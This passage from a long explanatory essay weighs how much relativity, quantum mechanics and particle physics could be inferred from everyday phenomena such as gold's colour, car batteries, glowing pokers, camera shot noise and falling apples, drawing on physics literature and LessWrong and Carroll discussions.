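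The next terms in Burgess's list have unknown coefficients set by physics at higher energies, but they contribute to V only where the two masses are at the same point, so they do not affect the force between separated masses. Decoupling therefore hides gravity's quantum effects but leaves the force itself observable. *Quantum General Relativity and Effective Field Theory* (2022) goes further, stating that every theory of quantum gravity has to reduce to this effective theory. If so, we cannot use falling apples to choose between such theories. *The effective field theory treatment of quantum gravity* (2012) adds that general relativity and quantum mechanics work together normally at everyday scales.

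Sean Carroll's blog post *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* applies this reasoning to all of daily life. He says daily life depends on deeper physics only through the Core Theory, which includes general relativity. A commenter asks whether general relativity is necessary to explain the physics of everyday life. It isn't necessary for apples and tides, since Newton's theory is enough to explain them. Carroll's claim is about what everyday events depend on, and it leaves open how much of the Core Theory anyone could infer from them.

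### The caveman's clues

The strongest case for recovering relativity from ordinary experience appears in a LessWrong comment about what a superintelligence could learn from the life of a typical caveman. The commenter lists gold, which would not look yellow without relativity; the Sun, which has shone too long to be burning chemical fuel; and the dark night sky, which points to a universe with a beginning. The commenter also argues that if it takes ten clues to solve a puzzle, and they all fit together beautifully afterwards, fewer might have been enough.

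The other participant doubts that anyone could have produced relativity without the key observations it explains. The puzzle argument is also incomplete, because a good fit means only that a clue is probable under relativity. The likelihood ratio also depends on how probable the clue is under rival theories, which varies a good deal from clue to clue.

**Gold.** A metal's colour comes mainly from the light it absorbs when an electron jumps from a d orbital to an s orbital (orbitals are the states electrons can occupy in an atom). Silver needs ultraviolet light for this jump, so it reflects all visible colours about equally. *Relatively Yellow* (Silver, 2026) explains that electrons in gold atoms reach 58 per cent of the speed of light, which shrinks the outer 6s orbital and lowers its energy, while raising the energy of the outer 5d orbital. This narrows the gap between them enough for gold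 to absorb blue light and reflect the rest. According to *Relativity 4-ever?*, a calculation that leaves out relativity predicts that gold would be silvery.

Inferring relativity from gold's colour requires quantum mechanics, the number of electrons in a gold atom (79) and a way to calculate how they all interact. Someone who merely sees a yellow metal can explain it more simply by supposing that metals come in different colours. Copper is reddish because of the same kind of electron jump, and relativity has little to do with it. The sequence from copper to silver to gold is a better clue than gold alone, because absorption moves to higher energies in silver and back towards lower energies in gold, but recognising the clue requires a theory of what the sequence should be.

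The car battery is a modern device, but it is the everyday clue to relativity with the best numbers. A lead-acid cell produces about 2 volts as lead and lead dioxide react with sulphuric acid to form lead sulphate. In *Relativity and the lead-acid battery*, Ahuja, Blomqvist and colleagues (2010) calculated this voltage with and without relativity, using two computer programs and several approximations for the interactions between electrons. The average was 2.13 volts with relativity and 0.39 volts without it, compared with a measured 2.11 volts. A car battery has six cells in series, so by these figures it would supply a little over 2 volts without relativity, instead of 12.

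Most of the difference comes from lead dioxide. Relativity binds the 6s electrons of lead more tightly, which makes lead dioxide pull harder on the electrons that drive the current. Tin sits directly above lead in the periodic table and has similar chemistry, but no tin battery of this kind exists. Ahuja and colleagues compared the two metals using a simpler reaction, in which the metal and its dioxide combine into a monoxide. The measured voltage is +0.82 volts for lead and −0.085 volts for tin. When they left relativity out of their calculations, lead behaved much like tin. The relativistic part of the voltage was 0.86 volts for lead and 0.34 volts for tin. The ratio of tin to lead is 0.40, close to the 0.37 expected if such effects grow as the square of the nuclear charge.

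This is evidence, but much of it comes from the laboratory. Ahuja and colleagues used measured crystal structures and the measured energy of the reaction that forms sulphuric acid, because the methods of the time could not model the liquid at each level of relativity. The 0.39 volts is also a calculated figure, which nobody can check in a world without relativity, and different methods give values from 0.21 to 0.55 volts. A driver with a voltmeter learns that the battery gives 12 volts, which many combinations of chemicals could produce.

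The history is a reason for caution, because these clues did not lead anyone to relativity. Chemists knew gold's colour and lead's odd chemistry long before Einstein published the theory in 1905. Paul Dirac wrote down the relativistic equation for the electron in 1928, but a year later he wrote that relativity was unimportant for ordinary chemical reactions. Pekka Pyykkö, who also worked on the battery, and others made the case that it matters for heavy elements only in the 1970s, through calculations. *Relativistic effects on properties of halogen group elements/ions* (2025) still cites 1.7 to 1.8 volts as relativity's share of the battery's voltage.

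If the Sun were made of hydrogen and the oxygen needed to burn it, it would last only two or three thousand years at its present brightness. Special relativity says that mass m is equivalent to an energy mc², and the Sun loses about four million tonnes of mass a second as it shines. The Sun's long life might therefore seem to be evidence for the formula.

Calculating how long the Sun could burn requires its mass and distance, which are hard to measure with the naked eye. In the third century BC, Aristarchus estimated that the Sun was about 20 times as far away as the Moon, but it is nearly 400 times as far. Millions of years of sunlight can also be explained without relativity, because a shrinking ball of gas releases gravitational energy, which could have kept the Sun shining for some 30 million years. Lord Kelvin relied on this source in 1862 when he argued that the Sun had probably shone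 for less than 100 million years. The commenter's evidence that evolution took millions of years is consistent with Kelvin's estimate. Ruling out gravitational energy requires showing that the Sun is hundreds of millions of years old or more, and geologists could firmly establish such an age only with radioactive dating.

Even the Sun's age of billions of years is mainly evidence for a new fuel, rather than for relativity. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases roughly five million times as much energy as burning it, because of the strong nuclear force. E = mc² holds for every source of energy, including a candle, which loses a tiny amount of mass as it gives off heat and light. In 1903, two years before Einstein published the formula, scientists suggested that radium might heat the Sun.

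The dark night sky shows that three assumptions cannot all be true: that space is infinite, that it is evenly filled with stars, and that it never changes. To see why, suppose they are all true, and divide space into thin shells of equal thickness around the Earth. A shell twice as far away contains four times as many stars, but each looks a quarter as bright, so every shell sends us the same amount of light. Because there are infinitely many shells, every line of sight should end on a star, and the whole sky should be as bright as the Sun's surface. Physicists call this conflict with the dark sky we see Olbers' paradox.

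General relativity can explain the dark night sky because it describes an expanding universe with a finite age, but the age alone accounts for most of the darkness. A typical line of sight would have to run for something like 10²³ light years before it met a star, and starlight has had less than 14 billion years to reach us. Edgar Allan Poe suggested in 1848 that the most distant light had not arrived yet, and Kelvin worked out a similar answer in 1901, both with Newton's physics. A finite number of stars would also explain the darkness. The dark sky is therefore good evidence against an infinitely old, unchanging universe with stars spread endlessly through it, but it hardly helps decide between Einstein and Newton. The stretching of light from receding galaxies is better evidence of expansion, but seeing it takes a telescope and a spectrograph.

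### Magnets and light

Magnets are a better clue to relativity than anything on the commenter's list, which leaves them out. Two parallel wires a metre apart that each carry one ampere in the same direction attract each other with a force of 2 × 10⁻⁷ newtons per metre of wire. In copper wires with a cross-section of one square millimetre, the electrons drift at less than a tenth of a millimetre per second, so v²/c² is about 6 × 10⁻²⁶. The magnetic force is still detectable because the electric forces behind it are so large. Without positive charges in the wires to cancel them, the electrons would push the wires apart with about 3 × 10¹⁸ newtons per metre. Multiplying this electric force by v²/c² gives the magnetic force.

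Special relativity explains why the cancellation is imperfect. Moving objects contract along their direction of motion, so observers who move differently disagree about the spacing of charges in a wire. A wire that is neutral for someone standing beside it has a slight net charge in the frame of an electron drifting along the other wire. In that frame, an electric force attracts the electron, and the bystander describes the same force as magnetic. Given electric forces and special relativity, something like magnetism has to exist. A fridge magnet is harder to explain, because its field comes mostly from electron spin, which takes quantum mechanics to describe.

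But a reasoner can treat magnetism as a force of its own, as physicists did for most of the nineteenth century. James Clerk Maxwell's equations of the 1860s describe electricity, magnetism and light with great accuracy, and he derived them without relativity. The equations contain a fixed speed, which Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had found in 1856 by comparing electric and magnetic forces, and it matched the speed of light. Maxwell and his contemporaries assumed this speed was relative to an invisible medium, the ether.

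Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity begins with a magnet and a coil. The same current flows whether the magnet moves towards the coil or the coil moves towards the magnet, but the theory of the time explained the two cases differently. Similarly, passengers on a smooth train cannot feel its speed. Anyone who takes both facts seriously and trusts Maxwell's equations has good reason to consider special relativity. Physicists did not abandon the ether at once, though. In Hendrik Lorentz's version of the ether theory, objects shrink and clocks slow as they move through the ether, and its predictions match Einstein's.

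A video from an ordinary camera is unlikely to give the same result, though some LessWrong commenters think it would, since light is in every frame. One says the constancy of the speed of light can "easily be rederived from visual artifacts". But light crosses a five-metre room in 17 nanoseconds, and a frame lasts two million times as long. Shadows, highlights and colour fringes look the same whether light takes 17 nanoseconds or no time at all, so most programs that draw realistic images leave the travel time out.

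A microwave oven can be used to estimate the speed of light. With the turntable removed, it melts chocolate in spots roughly 6 centimetres apart, which is half a wavelength. Doubling that distance and multiplying by the frequency printed on the oven, 2.45 billion cycles a second, gives about 300,000 kilometres per second. We need a theory of waves to know that this is their speed, and the measurement doesn't show whether a moving observer would get the same value.

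### Which senses of "infer" the clues support

Everyday clues can do more than suggest special relativity. Magnets and smooth trains make the theory worth considering, and the battery can strongly favour it if the reasoner already knows quantum mechanics and the make-up of lead. If the calculation's typical error is 0.2 volts, which is about how well Ahuja and colleagues say they reproduce the measured voltage, the prediction without relativity misses by more than eight times that error. One voltmeter reading gives more information about relativity than a trillion frames of falling apples. It also gives a rough value for c. The relativistic part of the voltage scales approximately as 1/c², so an error of 0.2 volts in 1.74 puts c within about 6 per cent. All this assumes that no other unknown effect grows with the charge of the nucleus.

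Gold and the battery both test how fast electrons move near heavy nuclei, so the second adds less evidence than it would on its own. The clues therefore do not multiply as the puzzle argument implies, and neither one tests gravity.

A reasoner can infer a curved spacetime that involves c by combining special relativity with the fact that gravity accelerates all objects equally, but this does not single out Einstein's equations of general relativity. In 1913 Gunnar Nordström published another theory of gravity consistent with special relativity, and within a year Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that it also describes gravity as curved spacetime.

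| Theory | Things fall alike | Finite c built in | Extra turn of Mercury's orbit per century | Bending of starlight at the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton–Cartan | Yes | No | None | None, or 0.87 arcseconds if light falls like matter |
| Nordström | Yes | Yes | About 7 arcseconds, backwards | None |
| Einstein | Yes | Yes | 43 arcseconds, forwards | 1.75 arcseconds |

Apples, tides, magnets, batteries and the night sky fit Nordström's theory of gravity about as well as Einstein's. Physicists rejected Nordström's theory because of telescope observations of Mercury's orbit and the 1919 eclipse. Without those observations, a reasoner would need reasons other than the data to prefer Einstein's equations.

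## What everyday things reveal about quantum mechanics

Relativity mostly appears in everyday things as a small correction, but quantum mechanics sets their size and hardness. Chemical bonds and photons of visible light both have energies of a few electronvolts. At these energies, decoupling hides top quarks but not Planck's constant, which affects ordinary matter at first order.

### Why atoms have a size

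In quantum mechanics an electron behaves partly like a wave, and a shorter wavelength means a larger momentum. Confining an electron to a region of size r therefore gives it a momentum of about ħ/r, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, use this to reproduce an estimate by the physicist Victor Weisskopf. The energy of an electron of mass m and charge −e near a proton is roughly

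E(r) = ħ²/2mr² − e²/4πε₀r

The first part is the energy of motion and the second is the electrical attraction, whose strength depends on the constant ε₀. Halving r doubles the attraction but quadruples the energy of motion, so beyond some point it takes energy to squeeze the atom further. The energy is lowest at

a₀ = 4πε₀ħ²/me² ≈ 0.053 nanometres

where E is −13.6 eV, the energy of a hydrogen atom. A bond between two carbon atoms is about three times as long as a₀, so its energy should be about a third of 13.6 eV, or 4.5 eV. The measured value is 3.6 eV.

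The density of solids follows in the same way. In *Connecting microscopic physics with the macroscopic properties of materials*, Lucas (2014) divides the mass of a hydrogen atom by a₀³ and gets 16,000 kilograms per cubic metre, close to the 22,000 of osmium, the densest metal. If Planck's constant were 1 per cent larger, a₀ would be 2 per cent larger and solids about 6 per cent less dense. Doubling the mass of the top quark would change the proton's mass by a similar percentage.

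In a 1975 article quoted on the website Today in Science History, Weisskopf lists six constants that should be enough to express the properties of matter on Earth: the masses of the proton and the electron, the electron's charge, the speed of light, Newton's G and, "most importantly", Planck's constant. *Introduction to Solid State Physics* (2021), a set of lecture notes, explains that if we measure lengths in units of a₀ and energies in units of 27.2 eV, the equation for a solid contains only pure numbers, and all the variety of solids comes from differences in those numbers.

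### Why matter does not collapse

In classical physics, an electron orbiting a nucleus would radiate light and spiral into the nucleus in about 10⁻¹¹ seconds. The charges couldn't stay at rest either, because Samuel Earnshaw proved in 1842 that electric forces alone cannot hold charges in a stable arrangement. The energy estimate above explains why a single atom is stable, but not why a stone is.

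Lieb (2003), in *Quantum Mechanics, The Stability of Matter and Quantum Electrodynamics*, explains how the stability of a stone differs from that of an atom. An atom is stable if its lowest possible energy is finite. For a stone with N electrons and K nuclei, the lowest energy must also stay above C(N + K), where C is a negative number that doesn't depend on the stone's size. Otherwise the binding energy per particle would keep growing as stones got bigger, and putting two stones together could cause an explosion.

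Freeman Dyson and Andrew Lenard proved in 1967 that such a number exists. Their proof relies on the exclusion principle, under which no two electrons can occupy the same quantum state. Dyson showed that without this principle, the binding energy would grow at least as fast as N^(7/5). Two equal stones joined together would then have about 2.6 times the binding energy of one, so joining them would release more than half the energy needed to separate one stone into its particles. Dyson and Lenard's value for C was about −10¹⁵ eV for hydrogen. Lieb and Walter Thirring improved this to about −20 eV in 1975, close to the energy of a real hydrogen atom.

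Two stones that touch quietly are therefore evidence for quantum mechanics, but only to someone who already knows that stones consist of electrons and nuclei. If atoms were hard and impenetrable, as Newton thought, there would be nothing to explain. Lieb dates the puzzle to the discoveries of the electron and the nucleus, and the evidence for the nucleus came from firing alpha particles at gold foil. Even someone who knows about both could not infer the exclusion principle from solid stones alone. According to *Methods of modern mathematical physics* (2018), the principle acts in the proof as an effective repulsion, and matter made of other particles can also be stable if those particles repel each other strongly enough.

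Wolfgang Pauli reached the exclusion principle in December 1924 by studying how magnetic fields split the spectral lines of atoms, rather than by observing everyday objects (Straumann 2004, *The Role of the Exclusion Principle for Atoms to Stars*). According to a *Book review* (2011) of a textbook by Lieb and Robert Seiringer, nobody seems to have had even a rough derivation of the stability of bulk matter, such as stones, before 1967. By then, physicists had had the right theory for four decades.

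Lieb also argues that a theory of electrons, nuclei and light, perhaps with a cutoff at a few million electronvolts, should be enough to explain ordinary matter without the theory of quarks.

### Stiffness and the blade of grass

The stiffness of Yudkowsky's bent blade of grass is a better clue to quantum mechanics than to general relativity.

Stiffness has the units of energy divided by volume. Trachenko (2022), in *Properties of condensed matter from fundamental physical constants*, estimates a solid's resistance to compression as the binding energy per atom divided by the volume per atom. Using 13.6 eV for the energy and a₀³ for the volume gives 14,700 gigapascals (GPa). This is an upper limit, because atoms in real solids are farther apart and less tightly bound. In diamond the spacing is about three times a₀, so the volume is about 27 times larger and the estimate falls to 540 GPa. The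 measured value is about 450 GPa. Lucas makes a similar estimate for glass, using the weaker forces between molecules, and gets 50 GPa, compared with a measured stiffness of about 60 GPa.

In terms of the constants, Trachenko's limit is proportional to

m⁴e¹⁰/ħ⁸

An observer can therefore learn at most one combination of constants from a measured stiffness. If Planck's constant were twice as large and the electron four times as heavy, the limit would be the same, and so would a₀ and the energy of hydrogen. As long as the electrons move slowly and the nuclei stay still, the equation for the electrons in a solid contains ħ and m only in the form ħ²/m, so an observer could not separate the two constants even with a complete list of bond lengths, bond energies and stiffnesses. The observer would also need to measure something that involves frequency, such as the colour of light.

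The stiffness estimate is also a weaker test of quantum mechanics than it looks. Given that atoms in diamond are a = 0.154 nanometres apart, classical electrostatics gives a stiffness of e²/4πε₀a⁴, or about 410 GPa. Planck's constant is needed to explain the spacing, but it adds little to the estimate once the spacing is known.

Grass is much softer than diamond. *The mechanical principles behind the golden ratio distribution of veins* reports measured stiffnesses of 0.04 to 2.15 GPa for the soft tissue of leaves and 0.099 to 23 GPa for their veins. These are 600 to 370,000 times lower than Trachenko's limit. This is partly because a leaf consists of water-filled cells with thin walls. Another reason is that long-chain molecules can resist stretching mainly because of their random thermal motion, so their stiffness depends on temperature rather than the strength of chemical bonds. Lucas estimates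 0.1 to 4 GPa for such materials, which overlaps the range for leaves. Lucas thinks the chains in wood pack too firmly for this effect to matter, but a photograph can't show whether the same is true of a particular blade of grass.

The photograph also shows only the ratio of the blade's stiffness to its weight, as the springy-beam model implied. *Mechanics of pressurized cellular sheets*, which models moss leaves, expresses this ratio as a length, the cube root of the ratio of bending stiffness to weight per unit area. A leaf much longer than this flops over. For a flat ribbon 0.2 millimetres thick, with a stiffness of 1 GPa and the density of water, the length is about 7 centimetres.

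Water pressure makes it even harder to infer stiffness from the picture. *Rigidity control mechanism by turgor pressure in plants* shows that pressure inside the cells puts the outer layer of a soft stem under tension, which reduces how far it sags. A fresh blade and a wilted one contain much the same molecules, held together by the same forces, yet they bend very differently. At best, an observer could get a rough value of ħ²/m from the grass, and only after working out by some other means what the grass is made of.

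### Glow, heat and colour

Hot objects are more informative because their light has a frequency. A poker begins to glow dull red at about 500 °C, then turns orange and finally yellowish white, and other materials glow in much the same colors at the same temperatures. In classical physics, every possible vibration of light has the same average energy, kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The number of possible vibrations near a given frequency grows as the square of that frequency, so classical physics predicts that any hot object should look bluish and that even a cold poker should shine.

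In quantum mechanics a vibration of frequency ν can gain energy only in steps of hν, where h is Planck's constant. If a step is much larger than kT, the vibration has almost no energy. This removes most of the blue light from a poker's glow:

| Object | Temperature | Blue light per unit of red, classical | Blue light per unit of red, quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-hot poker | 1,000 K | 2.4 | 0.00004 |
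| Filament of a light bulb | 3,000 K | 2.4 | 0.08 |
| Surface of the Sun | 5,800 K | 2.4 | 0.5 |

(The figures compare equal small ranges of frequency around 450 and 700 nanometres.)

A red glow is therefore strong evidence against the classical theory of heat and light. It is much weaker evidence for the exact quantum formula, because a formula that Wilhelm Wien published in 1896 fits the visible glow almost as well. For red light from a filament at 3,000 K, the two formulas differ by about 0.1 per cent. Max Planck found the correct formula in October 1900, after Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum made measurements in Berlin showing that Wien's formula failed for long-wavelength infrared light from a heated cavity.

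Heat capacity shows the same energy steps. Classical physics predicts that it takes about 25 joules to warm one mole of any simple solid by one degree, at any temperature. Most metals come close to this at room temperature, but diamond doesn't. In 1907 Einstein explained measurements in which diamond's heat capacity rose from about 3 joules at −51 °C to 23 joules at 985 °C. Diamond's light, tightly bound atoms vibrate so fast that at low temperatures most of them can't gain even one step of energy.

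The speed of sound in air depends on the air's heat capacity. Air is mostly nitrogen, and a nitrogen molecule is two atoms joined by a springy bond. In classical physics the vibration of this bond would absorb heat, and sound would travel at about 329 metres per second at 20 °C. It actually travels at 343, because the vibration can gain energy only in steps of about 0.29 eV, more than ten times kT, and so absorbs almost no heat. An echo from a cliff 100 metres away therefore returns after 0.58 seconds instead of 0.61, a difference that can be measured by recording a clap and its echo on a phone.

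The observer would have to know the temperature, because cooling the air by 24 degrees slows sound by the same amount. There is also a classical explanation, that the molecules are rigid and can't vibrate. James Clerk Maxwell saw the difficulty long before quantum mechanics and called it the greatest that the molecular theory had met.

Atoms also emit light in sharp colours. Table salt turns a gas flame yellow because sodium atoms emit light at about 589 nanometres, or 2.1 eV per photon. A red car looks dull brown or grey under an old sodium street lamp, which shows that the lamp gives off almost no colour but yellow. A classical atom might also vibrate at a definite frequency, as a bell does. It is more surprising that all sodium atoms share the same frequency, since electrons in classical orbits could circle at any frequency. Niels Bohr's 1913 explanation used the precise wavelengths of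 hydrogen's spectral lines, which Johann Balmer had fitted to a formula in 1885.

### The apple's path

An apple's motion shows none of this. Its wavelength, h divided by its momentum, is about 1.5 × 10⁻³³ metres after a fall of one metre, about 10¹⁸ times smaller than a proton. The evidence for a wave is interference, in which different routes to the same place reinforce or cancel each other. This produces bands that are closer together when the wavelength is shorter, and an apple's would be far too fine for any instrument to detect. Equivalently, Planck's constant is tiny compared with the apple's action.

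Interference would disappear even if the wavelength were larger. Interference requires that nothing in the surroundings carries a record of which route the object took. But about 3 × 10²⁵ air molecules hit an apple every second. Each has a wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres, so its direction after the collision depends on the apple's position to roughly that precision. Sunlight adds about 10¹⁹ photons a second. Physicists call the resulting loss of interference decoherence. They have seen interference with particles of thousands of atoms, but only in a high vacuum.

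The electrons inside the apple keep their quantum behaviour despite the same collisions. Mehta and Kondev point out that the thermal energy at room temperature, about 0.026 eV, is about 500 times smaller than the 13.6 eV needed to ionize hydrogen and about 100 times smaller than the energy of a chemical bond. An air molecule therefore almost never has enough energy to knock an electron out of its lowest state. This is why quantum mechanics can determine the apple's stiffness and colour while the apple falls along a Newtonian path.

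### Three colour channels

Each pixel in a colour camera usually sits behind a red, green or blue filter and adds up all the light that gets through, so the camera reduces the spectrum at each point of the picture to three numbers. The pure yellow of a sodium lamp and a mixture of red and green from a screen can produce the same three numbers, although only the sodium light has a sharp spectral line.

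Some commenters suggested that an AI could learn about light from chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that appear because a lens bends blue light more than red. titotal accepts that the AI might notice the colour channels behaving differently, but replies that it could not reconstruct a spectrum from three numbers. titotal adds that even a full spectrum would not help, because the glow of a hot object depends on temperature and the AI doesn't know what temperature is.

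The objection about channels is strong. The objection about temperature is weaker, because a reasoner with the full spectra of a cooling poker could estimate the temperature from them. Wien showed in 1893 that the spectra at different temperatures have the same shape once we rescale frequency and brightness.

Some scenes, unlike an apple on a table, also spread light out by wavelength before it reaches the camera. A rainbow does, but it is only about two degrees wide and the Sun is half a degree wide, which blurs the rainbow's colours by roughly 80 nanometres. Most of the dark lines that atoms leave in sunlight are less than a nanometre wide, so the blur hides them. A compact disc separates wavelengths more sharply because its closely spaced tracks send each one in a different direction. The reflection of a small fluorescent lamp in a disc can break up into separate coloured images of the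 lamp. An ordinary camera can record these images, and their positions preserve wavelength information that is lost in the camera's filters.

### The noise in the picture

Almost every camera frame contains a quantum effect called shot noise. Most light sources emit photons at random times, so if a pixel absorbs n photons on average, the actual number varies by about √n from frame to frame. The variance therefore equals the mean, and bright areas have more noise than dark ones.

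Sanguinetti, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum random number generation on a mobile phone*, measured photon shot noise with the camera of a Nokia N9. They lit the sensor evenly with an LED and used only the green pixels, at a setting where each absorbed photon raised the digital reading by about 1.9 steps. The ratio of variance to mean in the photon count stayed close to 1 over a wide range of brightness. It was much higher in dim light, where electronic noise dominated, and fell near 450 photons, where the pixels saturated. At an average of 410 photons, the shot noise was about 20 photons and the electronic noise 3.3. They estimated that each pixel supplied 6.4 bits of quantum randomness, and turned such readings into random numbers that passed standard statistical tests.

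Later devices use the same noise. *A Compact Quantum Random Number Generator Based on Balanced Detection* (2024) describes a generator built from off-the-shelf components, and *Quantum random number generation using spatial quantum noise of light* (2026) describes one that uses the variation in noise across a light beam, recorded by a scientific camera.

A reasoner who knew nothing about sensors could discover shot noise by subtracting one frame of a still background from the next and plotting the variance of the difference against brightness. With the raw readings of the Nokia's sensor, half this variance would rise in a straight line with a slope of about 1.9, the amount one photon adds to a reading. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels is enough to measure the overall noise to better than 1 per cent. Two or three frames could therefore show that the picture consists of grains, though they fall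 far short of distinguishing two theories of gravity.

Ordinary video makes this much harder. Cameras usually store brightness raised to a power of about 1/2.2, which almost cancels the growth of shot noise with brightness. Making the scene ten times brighter then lowers the variance by about a fifth. Compression removes much of the remaining noise. A strong reasoner could guess the power and undo it, but other combinations of encoding and electronic noise might also fit.

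Even clean raw data would not establish quantum mechanics. The straight line shows that the signal arrives in equal, independent lumps, but not whether the lumps come from the light or from the electric charge in the sensor. Sanguinetti and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that the noise comes from the light, and they note that one cannot separate quantum noise from electronic noise in a single reading. Passing the randomness tests doesn't show that the noise is quantum either, because good computer algorithms also pass such tests. And since the pixel doesn't record each photon's energy or frequency, the noise gives no value for Planck's constant.

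### The measurements that decided it

Each of these everyday facts has an explanation without quantum mechanics. Physicists rejected those explanations after experiments that isolated one variable at a time:

| Everyday fact | Explanation without quantum mechanics | Experiment that counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Solids keep their shape | Atoms are hard balls | A few alpha particles bounce back from thin gold foil while most pass through (1909) |
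| Sound travels at 343 metres per second | Air molecules are rigid | Hydrogen gas, when cold enough, loses even the share of heat due to rotation (1912) |
| Atoms emit sharp colours | Atoms ring like bells | Electrons crossing mercury vapour lose energy in steps of 4.9 eV (1914) |
| Pictures are grainy | Light is a stream of classical particles or a classical wave | Single photons never set off two detectors at once, yet still show interference (1986) |

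Robert Millikan's photoelectric experiments, published in 1916, supplied the link between energy and frequency that the camera does not. He shone light of one colour at a time on a metal and measured the voltage needed to stop the fastest electrons that came out. Einstein had predicted that their energy would be hν − W, where W is the energy an electron needs to leave the metal. Because W is constant for a given metal, Millikan could vary the frequency and calculate Planck's constant from the slope of a straight line. His value was within 1 per cent of the modern one, although he still doubted Einstein's idea that light consists of particles.

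## What everyday things reveal about particles

Relativity and quantum mechanics both shape ordinary matter, but most of the Standard Model's particles hardly affect it. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, describes everyday objects as electrons and roughly 254 kinds of stable atomic nucleus, interacting through electromagnetism and gravity. Heavier particles decay almost at once, and neutrinos, which are very light and have no electric charge, pass through matter almost without effect. He makes an exception only for nuclear reactions.

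Even nuclei affect chemistry mainly through their mass and charge. The proton's radius is about 0.84 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, some 60,000 times smaller than a hydrogen atom's, and its size shifts hydrogen's lowest energy level by about three parts in ten billion. Physicists can measure this shift with lasers and calculate the radius from it, but they can't infer from it that protons contain quarks.

Without the Higgs field, electrons would have no mass and atoms could not form. But an observer cannot trace these effects back to the field, because chemistry depends only on the electron's mass, which is proportional to the product of the field's value and the electron's coupling to it. Any other pair of values with the same product would give the same chemistry.

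### Carroll's argument

Carroll uses this inventory to argue that physicists already know all the laws underlying everyday life. He assumes that an effective quantum field theory describes the world at low energies, and then checks whether the Core Theory could be missing anything:

1. Everyday processes involve little energy per particle. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts, and a proton in a speeding bullet has about 0.01 eV. Fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases 18 million eV. Carroll sets a generous ceiling of 10⁹ eV.
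2. Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ eV. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collide with over 10¹³ eV, but the particles inside each proton share that energy.
3. The known particles might have extra interactions, but in an effective theory these fade at energies far below the cutoff.
4. An unknown particle could matter to everyday objects only if it interacted with electrons or quarks fairly strongly. Colliders would have produced it by now unless it was too heavy.
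5. Particles too heavy for colliders would be rare. If they outweighed dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity, astronomers would have noticed. That allows about three particles of 10¹¹ eV per litre, while a litre of air contains 2.5 × 10²² molecules.
6. Unknown forces are too weak. Carroll cites experiments that exclude any new force as strong as gravity with a range above 0.1 millimetres, and in 2020 a group at the University of Washington lowered that distance to 0.04 millimetres. With a range of a thousandth of a millimetre, a new force could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism.

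The claim about colliders relies on a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. Suppose an unknown particle X scatters off an electron by exchanging a particle Y. The same mathematics then describes an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, annihilating into a Y that turns into an X and an anti-X. Any particle that can push on an electron can therefore be produced by colliding electrons and positrons with enough energy.

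The Large Electron–Positron Collider at CERN tested this with the Z boson, which can decay into any pair of particles that interact through the weak force and each have less than half its mass. Each extra way to decay shortens the Z's life, which widens the range of energies at which it can form. After subtracting the decays they could see, physicists attributed the rest of the width to invisible particles. Carroll quotes the result as 2.9840 ± 0.0082 types of neutrino, compared with three in the Standard Model. Physicists later corrected the calculated collision rate used to get this figure, changing it to 2.9963 ± 0.0074. Both values rule out another particle that interacts through the weak force as strongly as neutrinos do and has a mass below about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV.

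Carroll starts from the Core Theory, which has been tested almost entirely in laboratories, and shows that it is enough to explain everyday things. To infer the whole theory from everyday things, one would need them to depend on all of it, and they don't. Electrons, nuclei, electromagnetism and gravity would look the same in daily life if the heavy quarks were different. Carroll can ignore unknown particles because everyday things are insensitive to such details, and for the same reason someone observing apples and chairs could not discover the known heavy particles.

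A reader of Carroll's blog post *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* argued that people have direct access only to large-scale events, so if none of these depended on deeper physics, nobody could ever learn more about it. Another commenter's example helps to resolve this. A physicist drinks a beer to celebrate a new particle at the LHC, an everyday event that would not have happened without the particle. This event depends on the particle only through the detector, which is built to make large-scale events depend on particles.

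### If the deeper theory is something else

Some philosophers and physicists doubt that effective field theory covers whatever lies beneath the Core Theory. Ruetsche objects that renormalization-group arguments compare a theory only with others of the same general type, so they cannot guarantee anything about a successor of a different type. *The Utility of Quantum Field Theory* (Dine 2000) cites black holes and the energy of empty space as signs that effective theories may not fully describe gravity. Dimensional analysis suggests that empty space should have an energy density of about Λ⁴, where Λ is the cutoff. With Carroll's cutoff of 10¹¹ eV, this is about 10⁵⁵ times the value astronomers infer from the expansion of the universe. Carroll leaves the energy of empty space out of his discussion.

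Schneider (2024), in *Spacetime emergence*, describes another possible limit. Perhaps some effective theories that look acceptable, which physicists call the swampland, cannot come from any complete theory that includes gravity. If so, gravity would rule out some theories that low-energy data allow. Schneider also argues that general relativity's description of the overall shape of spacetime is not an effective description, because we have to assume that shape before we can treat the theory as effective.

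Carroll relies on what Weinberg called a "folk theorem". It says that a theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and special relativity, contains particles, and makes the results of distant experiments independent of each other. Carroll's argument therefore allows the deepest theory to be something else, such as one based on strings or a grainy spacetime. Nobody has proved the theorem rigorously, and Carroll lists some ways the argument could fail. For example, a force might depend on how an object's particles are arranged, so that a brain would produce it and a cantaloupe would not. He replies that experiments have tested the assumptions very accurately, and that sceptics should specify how they would change the equations.

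I think this reply is good enough for chairs and apples. The energy of empty space is a relevant term, while Carroll's argument needs only the irrelevant terms to be small, which experiments have checked directly. A deeper theory of a different type would also usually make inference from everyday things harder, because it would add to the candidates that look alike at low energies. A theory that mixes high and low energies would be an exception. Dine describes one in which an object cannot have exact positions along two directions at once, so short-distance effects reappear at long distances. Large, slow things could then carry information about high energies, but nobody has found evidence that our world is like this.

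### Processes that the stronger forces forbid

A tiny effect can still be noticeable if nothing larger produces the same result. This is the main weakness in the premise that low-energy events depend on high-energy physics only through a few constants and tiny corrections. Of the four known forces, only the weak force turns neutrons into protons or protons into neutrons, so every such change is evidence of it.

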